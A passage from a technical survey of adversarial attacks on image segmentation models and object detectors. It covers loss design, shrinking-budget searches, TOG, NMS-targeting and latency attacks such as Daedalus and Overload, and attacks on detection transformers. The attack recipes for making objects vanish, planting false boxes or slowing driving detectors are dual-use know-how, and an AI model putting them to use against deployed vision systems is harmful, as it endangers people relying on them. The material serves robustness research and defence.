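Song and colleagues ran EroSeg for 3 to 50 iterations on DeepLabV3 and PSPNet, with a budget of 8/255 on PASCAL VOC. At every number of iterations, it left a lower mIoU than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD, which concentrates on object regions and boundaries. After ten iterations, it left mIoU below 3%. But Agnihotri and colleagues had reported 0.69% for ten iterations of CosPGD on a DeepLabV3 with the same budget and dataset, so the CosPGD in this comparison may have been weak. Song and colleagues did not compare EroSeg with the Jensen-Shannon or masked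 losses. A comparison with plain masked cross-entropy would have been the most useful test of whether the order of attack matters.

### Shrinking the budget during the search

A better loss doesn't help if the search gets stuck. Croce and colleagues suspected that it was getting stuck, because for many images one loss found a much more damaging perturbation than another under the same budget. The models' gradients were still informative, since larger budgets steadily lowered accuracy. The search seemed to have trouble moving from one good perturbation to a better one.

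Their solution is to start with a budget larger than the final one and then shrink it. They split the iterations in the ratio 3:3:4 and allow changes of up to $2\epsilon$, then $1.5\epsilon$, then $\epsilon$. In a 300-iteration attack with a budget of 8/255, a pixel's red value of 120 may move between 104 and 136 for the first 90 iterations. The attack then clips its best result so far to the range from 108 to 132 and continues for another 90. It clips again to the range from 112 to 128 and uses the last 120 iterations to recover the progress lost to clipping. APGD sets the step size throughout.

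The idea comes from attacks on image classifiers that limit the sum of all changes instead of the largest one. Under that limit, the set of allowed images has an awkward shape, and starting from a larger set makes the search easier. Croce and colleagues conjecture that segmentation attacks face a similar difficulty because thousands of pixels share one perturbation.

They compared three ways to spend 300 iterations: a single run at the fixed budget, three runs of 100 iterations from random starting points, and the shrinking schedule. On the robust VOC model, the shrinking schedule reduced accuracy the most for almost every loss, and its advantage was largest at 12/255. Random restarts, a standard tool in attacks on classifiers, help only if different starts lead to different outcomes. Across five runs of the shrinking schedule with different random starts, the standard deviation of the average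 accuracy was at most 0.4 points, though the results for individual images may have varied more.

The adaptive step size alone helped less, and less consistently. Replacing PGD with APGD for 100 iterations of SegPGD lowered accuracy from 26.2% to 20.7% at 16/255 and from 45.8% to 43.3% at 12/255. It made almost no difference at 4/255. At 8/255, APGD left a higher mIoU than PGD (41.3% against 39.4%), although the paper describes APGD as consistently better.

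A search that works well on ordinary models can fail on robust ones. Croce and colleagues compared their search, APGD, with Rony and colleagues' ALMA prox. ALMA prox looks for the smallest perturbation that fools 99% of the pixels. On 160 VOC images, the two did about equally well against an ordinary model. Against the robust model, with perturbations of up to 32/255, APGD with masked cross-entropy fooled 99% of the pixels in every image. ALMA prox failed to do so on 77% of the images, even though it ran for 500 iterations and APGD for 300.

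### Telling the loss from the search

Two papers can report very different attack strengths for the same loss when they use different searches. On the robust VOC model at 12/255, the CosPGD loss left 56.6% of pixels correct in the tests by Croce and colleagues but only 34.6% in those by Matyasko and colleagues. Croce and colleagues got 56.6% using APGD with 100 iterations at a fixed budget, and 58.2% using plain PGD. Matyasko and colleagues ran every loss using APGD with 300 iterations, one random start and the shrinking budget.

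It would be natural to put the whole difference down to the search, but the other losses rule this out. The percentages of pixels still correct at 12/255 were:

| Loss | Croce and colleagues, 100 iterations, fixed budget | Croce and colleagues, 300 iterations, shrinking budget | Matyasko and colleagues, 300 iterations, shrinking budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59.9 | – | 53.1 |
| SegPGD | 43.3 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
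| Jensen-Shannon | 45.1 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 38.8 | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| CosPGD | 56.6 | – | 34.6 |

The two teams' results agree to within 0.2 points where both used the long search. The better search lowered accuracy by about 7 points for each of the first four losses but by 22 points for CosPGD, so about 15 points of the CosPGD drop need another explanation.

The difference probably comes from the formula, because Croce and colleagues used the weaker sigmoid version of CosPGD. When Agnihotri and colleagues ran the original softmax version at this budget on one of the robust models from Croce's team, it left an mIoU of 12.66%. Matyasko and colleagues report almost the same figure, 12.6%, for their CosPGD. The advantage of masked cross-entropy over CosPGD therefore shrinks from 18 points in the first column to 3 when the search is equal and the CosPGD formula is very likely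 the intended one.

Under these equal conditions, Matyasko and colleagues compared TsallisPGD with five other losses on seven models, ordinary and robust, at three budgets each. They ranked the six attacks in each of the 21 settings and averaged the ranks, so 1 would mean that an attack always came first:

| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, $q$ from −2 to 1 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
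| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

Across 21 settings, TsallisPGD came first or tied for first in 16 for accuracy and 13 for mIoU. It never left accuracy more than 0.8 points lower than its best competitor did, and on a robust Cityscapes model at 1/255 it was 1.4 points behind masked cross-entropy. Many of its wins were by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues' repeated runs of their own losses varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so another random start could reverse some of those wins.

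The sweep's advantage is consistency. Its closest competitor changes from one setting to the next, and each competitor does noticeably worse in some settings. On the robust VOC model at 12/255, TsallisPGD left 30.7% of pixels correct, masked cross-entropy 31.5% and CosPGD 34.6%. On the robust Segmenter at 8/255, TsallisPGD and CosPGD both left 34.0%, while masked cross-entropy left 36.0%. A tester with time for only one run can therefore use TsallisPGD without knowing which kind of setting a new model will be. Replacing plain cross-entropy matters far more than which replacement is used, since plain cross-entropy left 53.1% of pixels correct on the VOC model with the same search.

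Part of the sweep's benefit may also come from the search schedule. If $q$ rises evenly over all 300 iterations, it is between −2 and −1.1 while the attack is allowed twice the final budget, and above −0.2 once the budget has shrunk to its final size. On VOC and ADE20K, low values of $q$ worked best with large budgets and higher values with small ones, so the two schedules would work well together. Matyasko and colleagues did not test the sweep with a fixed budget.

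For mIoU, the comparison omits an important competitor, the class-balanced loss. At 12/255 on the robust VOC model, TsallisPGD reduced mIoU to 9.7%, the lowest of the six, but Croce and colleagues had already reached 6.6% with the balanced loss and the same kind of search. The balanced loss was also slightly stronger at 8/255 (38.1% against 39.0%), while TsallisPGD was stronger at 4/255 (64.7% against 69.0%). An attacker could multiply the Tsallis loss by the class weights, but neither team tried it.

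## Which parts of a detector should the loss attack?

A segmentation loss measures one kind of error, whereas a detector's training loss adds up errors in objectness, class and box position. An attacker can increase the whole sum or only one of its terms, and the choice affects how the detector fails and how badly.

### The terms of the loss

YOLOv3, a successor of the original YOLO, outputs 10,647 candidate boxes for a 416 × 416 image. Training assigns each true object to one of them. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write the loss as a sum over the candidates $i$, which in slightly shortened form is

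$$L = \sum_i \Big[ \mathbb{1}_i\,\ell(1, C_i) + \lambda_n (1-\mathbb{1}_i)\,\ell(0, C_i) + \lambda_b\, \mathbb{1}_i\, d(b_i, \hat b_i) + \mathbb{1}_i \sum_k \ell(y_{i,k}, \hat p_{i,k}) \Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 1 if candidate $i$ has an object and 0 otherwise, and $C_i$ is its objectness score. The loss $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy, so $\ell(1, C) = -\log C$ and $\ell(0, C) = -\log(1-C)$. The third term, $d$, is the sum of squared errors in the box's position and size, and the last term compares the predicted class probabilities with the true label. The constants $\lambda_n$ and $\lambda_b$ set the relative weights.

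Each term of the loss corresponds to a kind of failure. If an attack lowers the objectness of the boxes on a dog, the dog disappears from the output. If it raises the objectness of boxes on empty background, the detector reports objects that aren't there. Attacking the class term leaves the box in place with a wrong label, and attacking the box term moves or resizes the box. If the box moves too far, it counts as a false detection and the dog counts as missed, even though the label is right.

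Some detectors have no separate objectness score. SSD, a one-stage detector, treats background as one more class, so its class scores also determine whether an object is present. This may be partly why class scores have been the usual target. Of the 23 attacks that Nguyen and colleagues sort by target component, 20 act on class confidence and only seven on objectness.

### TOG: one attack with four goals

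TOG, short for "targeted objectness gradients", is ordinary PGD with a choice of losses. In their later paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow and colleagues define four versions:

| Goal | Loss | Objects assumed in the loss | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | full sum | the true ones | raise |
| Vanishing | objectness terms | none | lower |
| Fabrication | objectness terms | none | raise |
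| Mislabelling | full sum | the same boxes with wrong labels | lower |

The mislabelling attack needs the full sum of the loss terms because the objectness and box terms keep the boxes in place while the class term changes their labels.

Vanishing and fabrication use the same loss with opposite signs. If the image is labeled as containing no objects, $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 0 for every candidate, and the loss reduces to the sum of $-\log(1-C_i)$. Its derivative with respect to the logit behind the objectness score is $C_i$, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 has a gradient 90 times larger than one with 0.01. This suits the vanishing attack because it concentrates the attack on boxes that still show an object. In fabrication, the largest gradients come from false boxes that the attack has already created, which is the same flaw that cross-entropy has in segmentation.

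In one photograph of a person on a bicycle, the choice of loss determines how the detector fails. SSD300, a version of SSD for 300 × 300 images, detects both correctly before the attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, the vanishing attack removes all detections, and the fabrication attack fills the image with confident false boxes. The mislabelling attack relabels the person and bicycle as a dog and a horse if the attacker chooses the most likely wrong labels, or as two buses if the attacker chooses the least likely ones.

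The benchmark score hardly registers these differences. With the same budget and 10 iterations, Chow and colleagues measured the following mAP, in percent:

| Detector | Clean | Any error | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely | Mislabelling, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet53 | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
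| SSD300 | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet53, on COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

All rows except the last are for PASCAL VOC. Vanishing lowers mAP by reducing recall, because the detector no longer finds the objects. Fabrication lowers it mainly by reducing precision. For example, if a detector still finds the only dog in the test set, but 99 false dog boxes have higher confidence, precision is 1/100 when recall reaches 1, and the AP for dogs is 0.01.

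Fabrication beats the attack on the full sum in every row, although it uses only part of the loss. A likely reason is that the full sum is computed with the true objects as targets, so raising it lowers the objectness of the box assigned to a dog, for example, and raises that of the boxes around it. These boxes cover nearly the same part of the image and depend on nearly the same features, so the two changes conflict. Fabrication raises the objectness of all the boxes.

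The gap is small, however, because every score is already close to zero. A smaller budget would have separated the attacks better. Attacking only one loss term doesn't always help, since the vanishing attack was clearly weaker than the attack on the full sum on both SSD models.

Implementation details can also matter more than the choice of terms. The first TOG report used the full sum for all its attacks, and its formula for fabrication is almost the same as the later one for "any error", but uses the detected objects instead of the true ones. With the same budget and number of iterations, the first version reduced SSD512's mAP to 8.34% and the later one reduced it to 0.74%.

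The vanishing loss also works for a single perturbation shared by all images, though less well. After fitting one to 12,800 training images, Chow and colleagues reduced the Darknet53 version of YOLOv3 from 83.43% to 14.16% on VOC, but SSD512 only from 79.83% to 46.17%.

### Class and box gradients that disagree

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, studied the conflict between the class and box terms on an SSD with a VGG backbone. They first attacked each term alone with a single step and a budget of 8/255. Each attack both moved the boxes and lowered classification accuracy. They measured this before NMS, so the effect must come from the backbone that the two branches share. NMS also links the two predictions in the final output, because it uses the class scores to decide which boxes to keep.

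The two gradients nevertheless differed in size and often in direction, so they can conflict in the same way as the gradients of different pixels. If raising one red value increases the class loss with a slope of 0.2 and reduces the box loss with a slope of 0.5, PGD on the sum lowers the value, which makes the box worse but the correct class easier to recognise.

*Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) found the same kind of disagreement among all three YOLOv4 losses, including objectness. It argues that effective attacks should consider all three, which is different from summing them.

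Another weakness of adding the loss terms is that they have different scales. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 2.2 to a cross-entropy loss, while moving a box coordinate by 10 units adds 100 to a squared-error loss. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) points out that one term can grow without limit and dominate the sum, and proposes capping each term at a fixed value.

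Zhang and Wang's main experiment compares the class and box losses at the same budget, again 8/255, on PASCAL VOC. It covers an ordinary SSD and four that they trained on attacked images. The scores are mAP in percent:

| Attack used in training | Clean | After class-loss attack | After box-loss attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
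| full sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| class or box loss, whichever raises the sum more | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Attacking the box loss does slightly more damage to the ordinary SSD, but attacking the class loss does more damage to all four adversarially trained models, even the one trained only against box-loss attacks. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) also found that attacks on robust detectors disrupt class predictions more easily than box positions. Choosing the box loss because it works best on an ordinary SSD would therefore overestimate the robustness of the trained models by 3 to 10 points. Running both attacks and keeping the worse result for each image avoids this but doubles the computation.

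Among the four adversarially trained models, the one trained on the full sum has the lowest clean score and the lowest score under the class-loss attack. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), which uses attacked images as extra training data, reports a similar result, with attacks on the total loss working about as well as attacks on the class loss alone, or worse. Both findings suggest that the sum produces less useful attacks, but they concern what a detector learns from attacked images. Zhang and Wang did not run the full-sum attack on their finished models, so the TOG table remains the most direct comparison.

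### Attacking the proposals

In a two-stage detector, the attacker can go for the proposal network and leave the classifier alone. R-AP, from Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, does this by minimising

$$L = \sum_j z_j \log s_j + \sum_j z_j \Big[ (\Delta x_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j - \tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j - \tau)^2 \Big]$$

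Here $s_j$ is the objectness of proposal $j$. The factor $z_j$ is 1 if the proposal has an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and an objectness above 0.4, and 0 otherwise, so the attack drops a proposal once it is unlikely to lead to a detection. DAG has a similar rule for fooled proposals. The first sum lowers the objectness of the remaining proposals. The second pulls the corrections $\Delta x_j$, $\Delta y_j$, $\Delta w_j$ and $\Delta h_j$, which the network uses to fit an anchor to an object, towards a very large value, $\tau = 100{,}000$.

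With that value, the box-shape part of the loss has far larger gradients than the objectness part. The derivative of $\log s_j$ with respect to the objectness logit is $1 - s_j$, which is below 0.6 for every active proposal, while the derivative with respect to each correction is about −200,000. If the formula is taken literally, R-AP is almost entirely an attack on box shapes. Li and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, so their results don't show how much lowering the objectness contributes.

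R-AP limited the average size of the distortion instead of its largest value, allowing a root mean square change of about 8 on the 0–255 scale. On 3,000 COCO images, at an overlap threshold of 0.5, it reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 59.2% to 5.1% with a VGG backbone and from 64.8% to 17.3% with a ResNet-152 backbone. Random noise lowered the detectors' mAP by less than one point.

The attack on the proposal network carried over only partly to other detectors that use one, although Li and colleagues had hoped it would carry over to any of them. Noise computed on the VGG version reduced a ResNet-50 version from 59.5% to 47.9%. A half-strength sum of the noise from five backbones lowered R-FCN, which was not used to compute it, from 60.1% to 47.0%, and Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object, from 60.3% to 43.6%. Proposal networks do the same job in all these detectors, but they take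 features from different backbones.

Chow and colleagues also ran R-AP against the VOC Faster R-CNN in the TOG table. R-AP reduced mAP to 4.78%, compared with 3.56% for DAG, 2.64% for TOG's full sum and 0.14% for TOG's vanishing attack, which also targets objectness. The perturbation budgets differed, so these results don't show that R-AP is the weakest attack. By root mean square, TOG changed the images several times as much as R-AP did, although R-AP's largest single change was bigger.

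### Getting past non-maximum suppression

These attacks all compute the loss on the candidate boxes before NMS, where confidences and coordinates still change smoothly with the image, so they don't need a gradient through NMS. The detector then filters the altered candidates as usual, which may remove much of the attack's effect, since NMS reduces a thousand false boxes in the same place to one.

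Daedalus, an attack by Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, shapes the candidates so that NMS finds little to delete. For each class that the attacker chooses, it minimises the average of

$$\big(C_i \max_k \hat p_{i,k} - 1\big)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{WH}\right)^2$$

over the candidates that the detector assigns to that class. The first term raises the confidence of a box towards 1, so that it passes the confidence filter. The second shrinks the box, whose width and height are $w_i$ and $h_i$ in an image of size $W \times H$.

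Shrinking works because NMS deletes boxes only if they overlap enough. Two 100 × 100 boxes whose centres are 20 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them. If both shrink to 30 × 30 around the same centres, their IoU falls to 0.2 and both survive. At 20 × 20 they no longer overlap.

Wang and colleagues also tried to minimise the overlaps directly. IoU is differentiable as long as two boxes overlap, but 10,647 candidates form up to 57 million pairs. On ten COCO images, this pairwise loss took 2,376 seconds per image, against 1,337 for the shrinking loss. When an attack had to cut the loss by 70% to succeed, the pairwise version succeeded on 20% of the images and the shrinking version on 70%. A third version, which shrank the boxes and pushed their centres apart, fell between the other two in both time and success rate.

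Against YOLOv3, even the weakest setting of Daedalus made at least 90% of the final boxes false, and the strongest settings reached 99.9%. The detector's mAP fell from 45–59% to at most 17.8%, and to zero at all but the weakest settings. The attack also defeated soft-NMS, which lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, although Wang and colleagues built those attacks from a single image.

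Daedalus has no fixed perturbation budget. It balances a small perturbation against a low loss, and the average distortion rose about a hundredfold from the weakest setting to the strongest. The detector's near-total failure at the strong settings is therefore not comparable with TOG's results at a budget of 8/255.

The formula also suggests that confidence affects the loss more than box size does. For a 100 × 100 box in a 416 × 416 image with a confidence of 0.1, the confidence term is 0.81 and the size term only 0.003. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to shrink such a box until its confidence is close to 1. Later work on slowing detectors down tested whether shrinking boxes is necessary at all.

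### Slowing the detector down

NMS compares boxes with one another, so its running time depends on how many candidates reach it. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, exploit this to delay YOLO detectors with one perturbation that works on any image, such as each frame of a video. They minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

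- the shortfall $T - s_c$ of each candidate whose confidence $s_c$ is below the detector's threshold $T = 0.25$, added up and divided by the number of all candidates;
- the average area of the boxes that pass the threshold;
- one minus the best IoU between each original detection and any final box on the attacked image, averaged over the original detections.

The shortfall term excludes candidates that have already passed the threshold, so it avoids the weakness of TOG's fabrication loss, whose gradient is largest for boxes that are already confident. The last term keeps the real objects in the output so that the attack goes unnoticed. It depends on which boxes survive NMS, but the attack can treat that selection as fixed and differentiate only the coordinates of those boxes.

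Keeping the real objects conflicts with adding false ones. On driving images, YOLOv5 gave these averages, with the size limit measured by the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes:

| Perturbation | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| limit 30, real objects protected | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
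| limit 70, real objects not protected | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The protected version places its false boxes mostly at the sides of the image, where driving scenes have fewer objects. Random noise did not slow the detector.

Shapira and colleagues then applied the strongest perturbation to video clips. The average time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, almost entirely because of NMS, and the rate fell from about 40 frames a second to 16. The attacked video took 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 150%, not the 251% the paper reports.

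They also describe the worst-case cost of NMS as factorial in the number of candidates, which is far too high. If no box ever overlaps another, NMS compares the first box with $n-1$ others, the next with $n-2$, and so on, for a total of $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. For 19,200 candidates that is 184 million. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, correctly treat the cost as quadratic and approximate the running time as

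$$T_{\text{NMS}} = s\,\big(|\mathcal{C}|^2 + |\mathcal{B}|\,|\mathcal{C}|\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of candidates that enter, $|\mathcal{B}|$ the number of boxes that survive, and $s$ a constant for the hardware. For small numbers of candidates, fixed overheads hide the growth.

According to the formula, shrinking the boxes so that they all survive at most doubles the time, because there can't be more survivors than candidates. Doubling the number of candidates roughly quadruples it. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the terms for size and overlap and maximise only the sum of an increasing function of each candidate's confidence. They also divide the image into a grid and use a smaller step in cells that already contain many boxes.

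To test how the number of surviving boxes affects processing time, they attacked YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, and varied the overlap threshold of NMS. At the strictest setting, 550 boxes survived in the median image and processing took 200 milliseconds. When NMS deleted nothing, more than 24,000 boxes survived and processing took 245 milliseconds. The median time for the still smaller YOLOv5n varied less regularly, from 52 milliseconds at the strictest threshold to 129 at the default, 61 at a looser one and 139 with no deletion. The number of survivors clearly isn't the main cause of the delay, but these measurements are too noisy to show that it never matters.

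The delay depends heavily on the hardware. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, the attack raised the median time for YOLOv5s from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. On a continuous stream of attacked images, the rate dropped from 43.5 to 4.3 frames a second. On an A100, a data-centre processor, the average time rose only from 16 to 54 milliseconds. Simplifying the loss made the attack much faster to compute. Overload processed 16 images in about three minutes, while Daedalus took 145 minutes for ten.

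Overload is in effect a fabrication attack whose success is measured in milliseconds of latency. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) compared the detector's outputs after an Overload attack with its outputs after attacks on the ordinary training losses. The cosine similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95 for the objectness loss and between 0 and 0.2 for the class loss. On PASCAL VOC, Overload also lowered the mAP of YOLOv5s from 73.3% to 4.5%, and Phantom Sponges lowered it to 7.5%.

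Wang and colleagues used this similarity to build a defence that needs little compute. They trained detectors on objectness attacks directed mainly at the background, where false objects appear most easily. The trained YOLOv5s had an mAP of 53.3% under Overload and 68.9% on clean images. On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the frame rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second. The tests used three existing attacks, so they don't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed to get around it.

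A simpler precaution is to cap the number of candidates that NMS accepts. This limits the delay. But if the attack gives thousands of false boxes higher confidence than the real ones, the cap discards the real ones, and the slowdown attack becomes a vanishing attack. Detectors without NMS don't have this bottleneck.

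## Do the same attacks work on detection transformers?

Ordinary PGD works on DETR. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) attacked only the class predictions, for ten iterations with a budget of 10/255. On COCO, the attack cut the AP of DETR-R50, a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, from 42.0% to 9.5%.

Some attacks on convolutional detectors, however, depend on parts that DETR doesn't have. It has no dense map of objectness scores to suppress and no NMS to overload, and an attacker can create at most 100 false boxes, one for each query slot. DETR's Hungarian matching, which assigns objects to slots in the loss, is another obstacle.

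### A loss that changes its targets

Let $s(j)$ be the slot paired with object $j$, which has class $c_j$ and box $b_j$. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat s = \arg\min_s \sum_j \Big[ -\hat p_{s(j)}(c_j) + L_{\text{box}}\big(b_j, \hat b_{s(j)}\big) \Big]$$

The loss then adds the cross-entropy and box error of each paired slot to the cross-entropy of every unpaired slot, whose correct class is "no object".

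Suppose two slots lie over the same dog. Slot A has a dog probability of 0.9 and a box error of 0.2, and slot B has 0.3 and 0.1. In each slot, the remaining probability goes to "no object". A has the lower matching cost (−0.7 against −0.2), so the dog is matched to A, and an attacker who raises the loss pushes A's dog probability down. At 0.4 the two costs are equal, and just below that the match switches to B. Ignoring the weights that DETR puts on the terms, the loss jumps from 1.47 to 1.81. A's target is now "no object", so raising the loss further means making A look less like background. A's dog probability can then rise again, undoing the attack's progress until the match switches back.

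The usual practice is to run the matching without gradients and treat the pairing as fixed for that step. Between switches this is exact, because a tiny change to the image doesn't alter the pairing. It misses only the jumps, which occur because DETR matches on raw probabilities but computes its loss with logarithms. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backpropagate through Hungarian in Your DETR?*, remove this mismatch by rewriting the loss as

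$$L = \sum_j C\big(s(j), j\big) - \sum_i \log \hat p_i(\varnothing), \qquad C(i,j) = -\log \hat p_i(c_j) + \log \hat p_i(\varnothing) + L_{\text{box}}(b_j, \hat b_i)$$

where $\varnothing$ is "no object". The last sum covers all slots and doesn't depend on the pairing, so the pairing with the lowest total $C$ also has the lowest loss. In the example, the switch now happens when A's dog probability reaches 0.32, and both pairings have a loss of 1.69 at that point. The loss bends there instead of jumping. Treating the best pairing as a constant then gives a valid generalised gradient, an extension of the ordinary gradient to functions with such bends.

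This version would suit an attacker, because raising it makes even the best pairing of slots and objects worse. Chen and colleagues tested it only in training. After 100 epochs, the model trained with it had an AP of 18.9%, compared with 24.1% for ordinary DETR.

Some evidence suggests that the switching matters in practice. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2026) used attacked images to repair detectors that someone had secretly trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One of these was DINO, a successor of DETR. The researchers attacked one object at a time and found that Hungarian matching could move the attack to different slots between steps. The repair worked significantly better when they instead attacked every prediction whose IoU with the object was above 0.5. This evidence is indirect because they measured the repaired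 detector rather than the attack. The new rule also covers several slots at once, which would help even if the matching never switched.

### Losses from every decoder layer

DETR's decoder refines its predictions layer by layer, and training normally applies a loss after each layer. Nazeri and colleagues use these intermediate losses in an attack based on Carlini-Wagner, an older method that balances the size of the perturbation against its effect instead of setting a fixed limit on the size.

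The attack begins with one small gradient step on the class losses of all the decoder layers. It then runs up to 200 iterations to minimise

$$\omega_1 \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \omega_2\, c\, f(x') - \omega_3 \sum_k J^k_{\text{box}} - \omega_4 \sum_k J^k_{\text{IoU}}$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked image, $f$ is the margin by which the correct class leads, $c$ sets how much that margin counts, and the weights $\omega$ come from a grid search. The two sums run over the decoder layers, including the last, and measure errors in box coordinates and overlap. Some of the printed formulas have the opposite sign, which would help the detector, but the text makes the aim clear. In this second stage, the class margin comes from the last layer, and the intermediate layers contribute only box errors.

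The table compares the attack with PGD and plain Carlini-Wagner, each at its strongest setting. Scores are AP in percent, and "dilated" models use a finer feature map:

| Model and dataset | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | With decoder losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50, COCO | 42.0 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| DETR-R50 dilated, COCO | 43.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| DETR-R101 dilated, COCO | 44.9 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
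| DETR-R50, KITTI | 37.8 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| DETR-R101 dilated, KITTI | 38.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

The extra losses clearly helped on the dilated COCO models, but on KITTI the attack was weaker than both other attacks. PGD had only 10 iterations, so even the COCO comparison is uneven. Nazeri and colleagues argue that their perturbations are less visible than PGD's, but they support this with example images rather than measurements. The size penalty also measures change from the image after the first gradient step, so it doesn't penalize that step.

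### AFOG: learning where to perturb

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, introduce AFOG, which learns a map of how strongly to perturb each part of the image. They call it an attention map, but it is separate from the transformer's own attention, so AFOG also works on convolutional detectors. The attacked image is

$$x' = \Pi\big(x + A \odot P\big)$$

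where $P$ is the perturbation, $A$ is the map, $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry, and $\Pi$ clips the result to the budget. The map starts at 1 everywhere. At each iteration, AFOG updates $P$ with the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, and $A$ with a normalised gradient that keeps the relative sizes. The loss combines class and box errors and uses the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer.

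By the chain rule, the gradient for an entry of $A$ is the image gradient times the current perturbation. If a red value has a perturbation of +4/255, its entry in $A$ grows when raising the value further would increase the loss and shrinks when raising it would reduce the loss. An entry of 1.5 would make the actual change +6/255.

The map can't exceed the budget, which applies to each colour value separately, so its benefit must come from finding a good perturbation sooner. In the ablation, the map lowered the remaining mAP by 15.1% on average and 30.6% at most. These are relative differences, so they amount to a few points of mAP.

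Yahn and colleagues tested AFOG on 12 detection transformers with a budget of 8/255 and 10 iterations. It reduced DETR-R50's mAP from 42.1% to 4.1%, but AlignDETR still scored 18.1% and DETA 25.6%. Their vanishing version, which pushes every slot towards "no object", lowered mAP further on 11 of the 12 models, including AlignDETR (to 1.6%) and DETA (to 3.7%).

Matching may explain part of the difference, because an empty set of objects leaves nothing to match, so the targets can't switch. It can't explain all of it, because the difference was largest on DETA, which assigns objects by overlap instead of Hungarian matching. The conflict between the class and box terms of the loss, which also weakens attacks on convolutional detectors, may matter as much.

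When AFOG failed, it was usually because the detector still found the main subject of the picture, such as a person. In two examples, the learned map had concentrated on the wrong region. On convolutional detectors, AFOG was about as strong as TOG, the earlier PGD attack on detector losses. AFOG reduced SSD300 to 0.50% mAP, compared with 0.86% for TOG's full-sum loss, but it reduced YOLOv3 only to 2.28%, compared with 0.56% for TOG.

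### Why gradients neglect the attention weights

The encoder of a detection transformer turns the backbone's feature map into tokens, one for each position. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed from its features. Comparing one token's query with every key gives a row of attention logits, and softmax turns the row into weights that add up to 1. The token's new features include the weighted average of all the values, so the features of a token on a dog's ear can include information from the rest of the dog.

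Softmax weakens the gradient through the attention weights, as it does for a very confident pixel. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own logit is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at $a = 0.5$ but only 0.001 at $a = 0.999$. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) compared the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights with the part that passes through the values. The median ratio of the first to the second was between 0.03 and 0.19 in DETR's six encoder layers. An ordinary attack therefore mostly changes what the tokens contain and treats the attention weights as nearly constant.

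Their attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the softmax by maximising the logits themselves. It places a small patch in a corner of the image and raises the average logit between all queries and the key at the patch, so that the whole image attends to the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues added this loss, on the first encoder layer, to a cross-entropy loss that pushes all predictions towards background. They tested it on 100 COCO images with 1,000 PGD steps and a 64 × 64 patch, which covered less than 0.64% of the image:

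| Model | Clean mAP | Cross-entropy | Both losses | Attention loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| DETR-R50 dilated | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.0 |
| DETR-R101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
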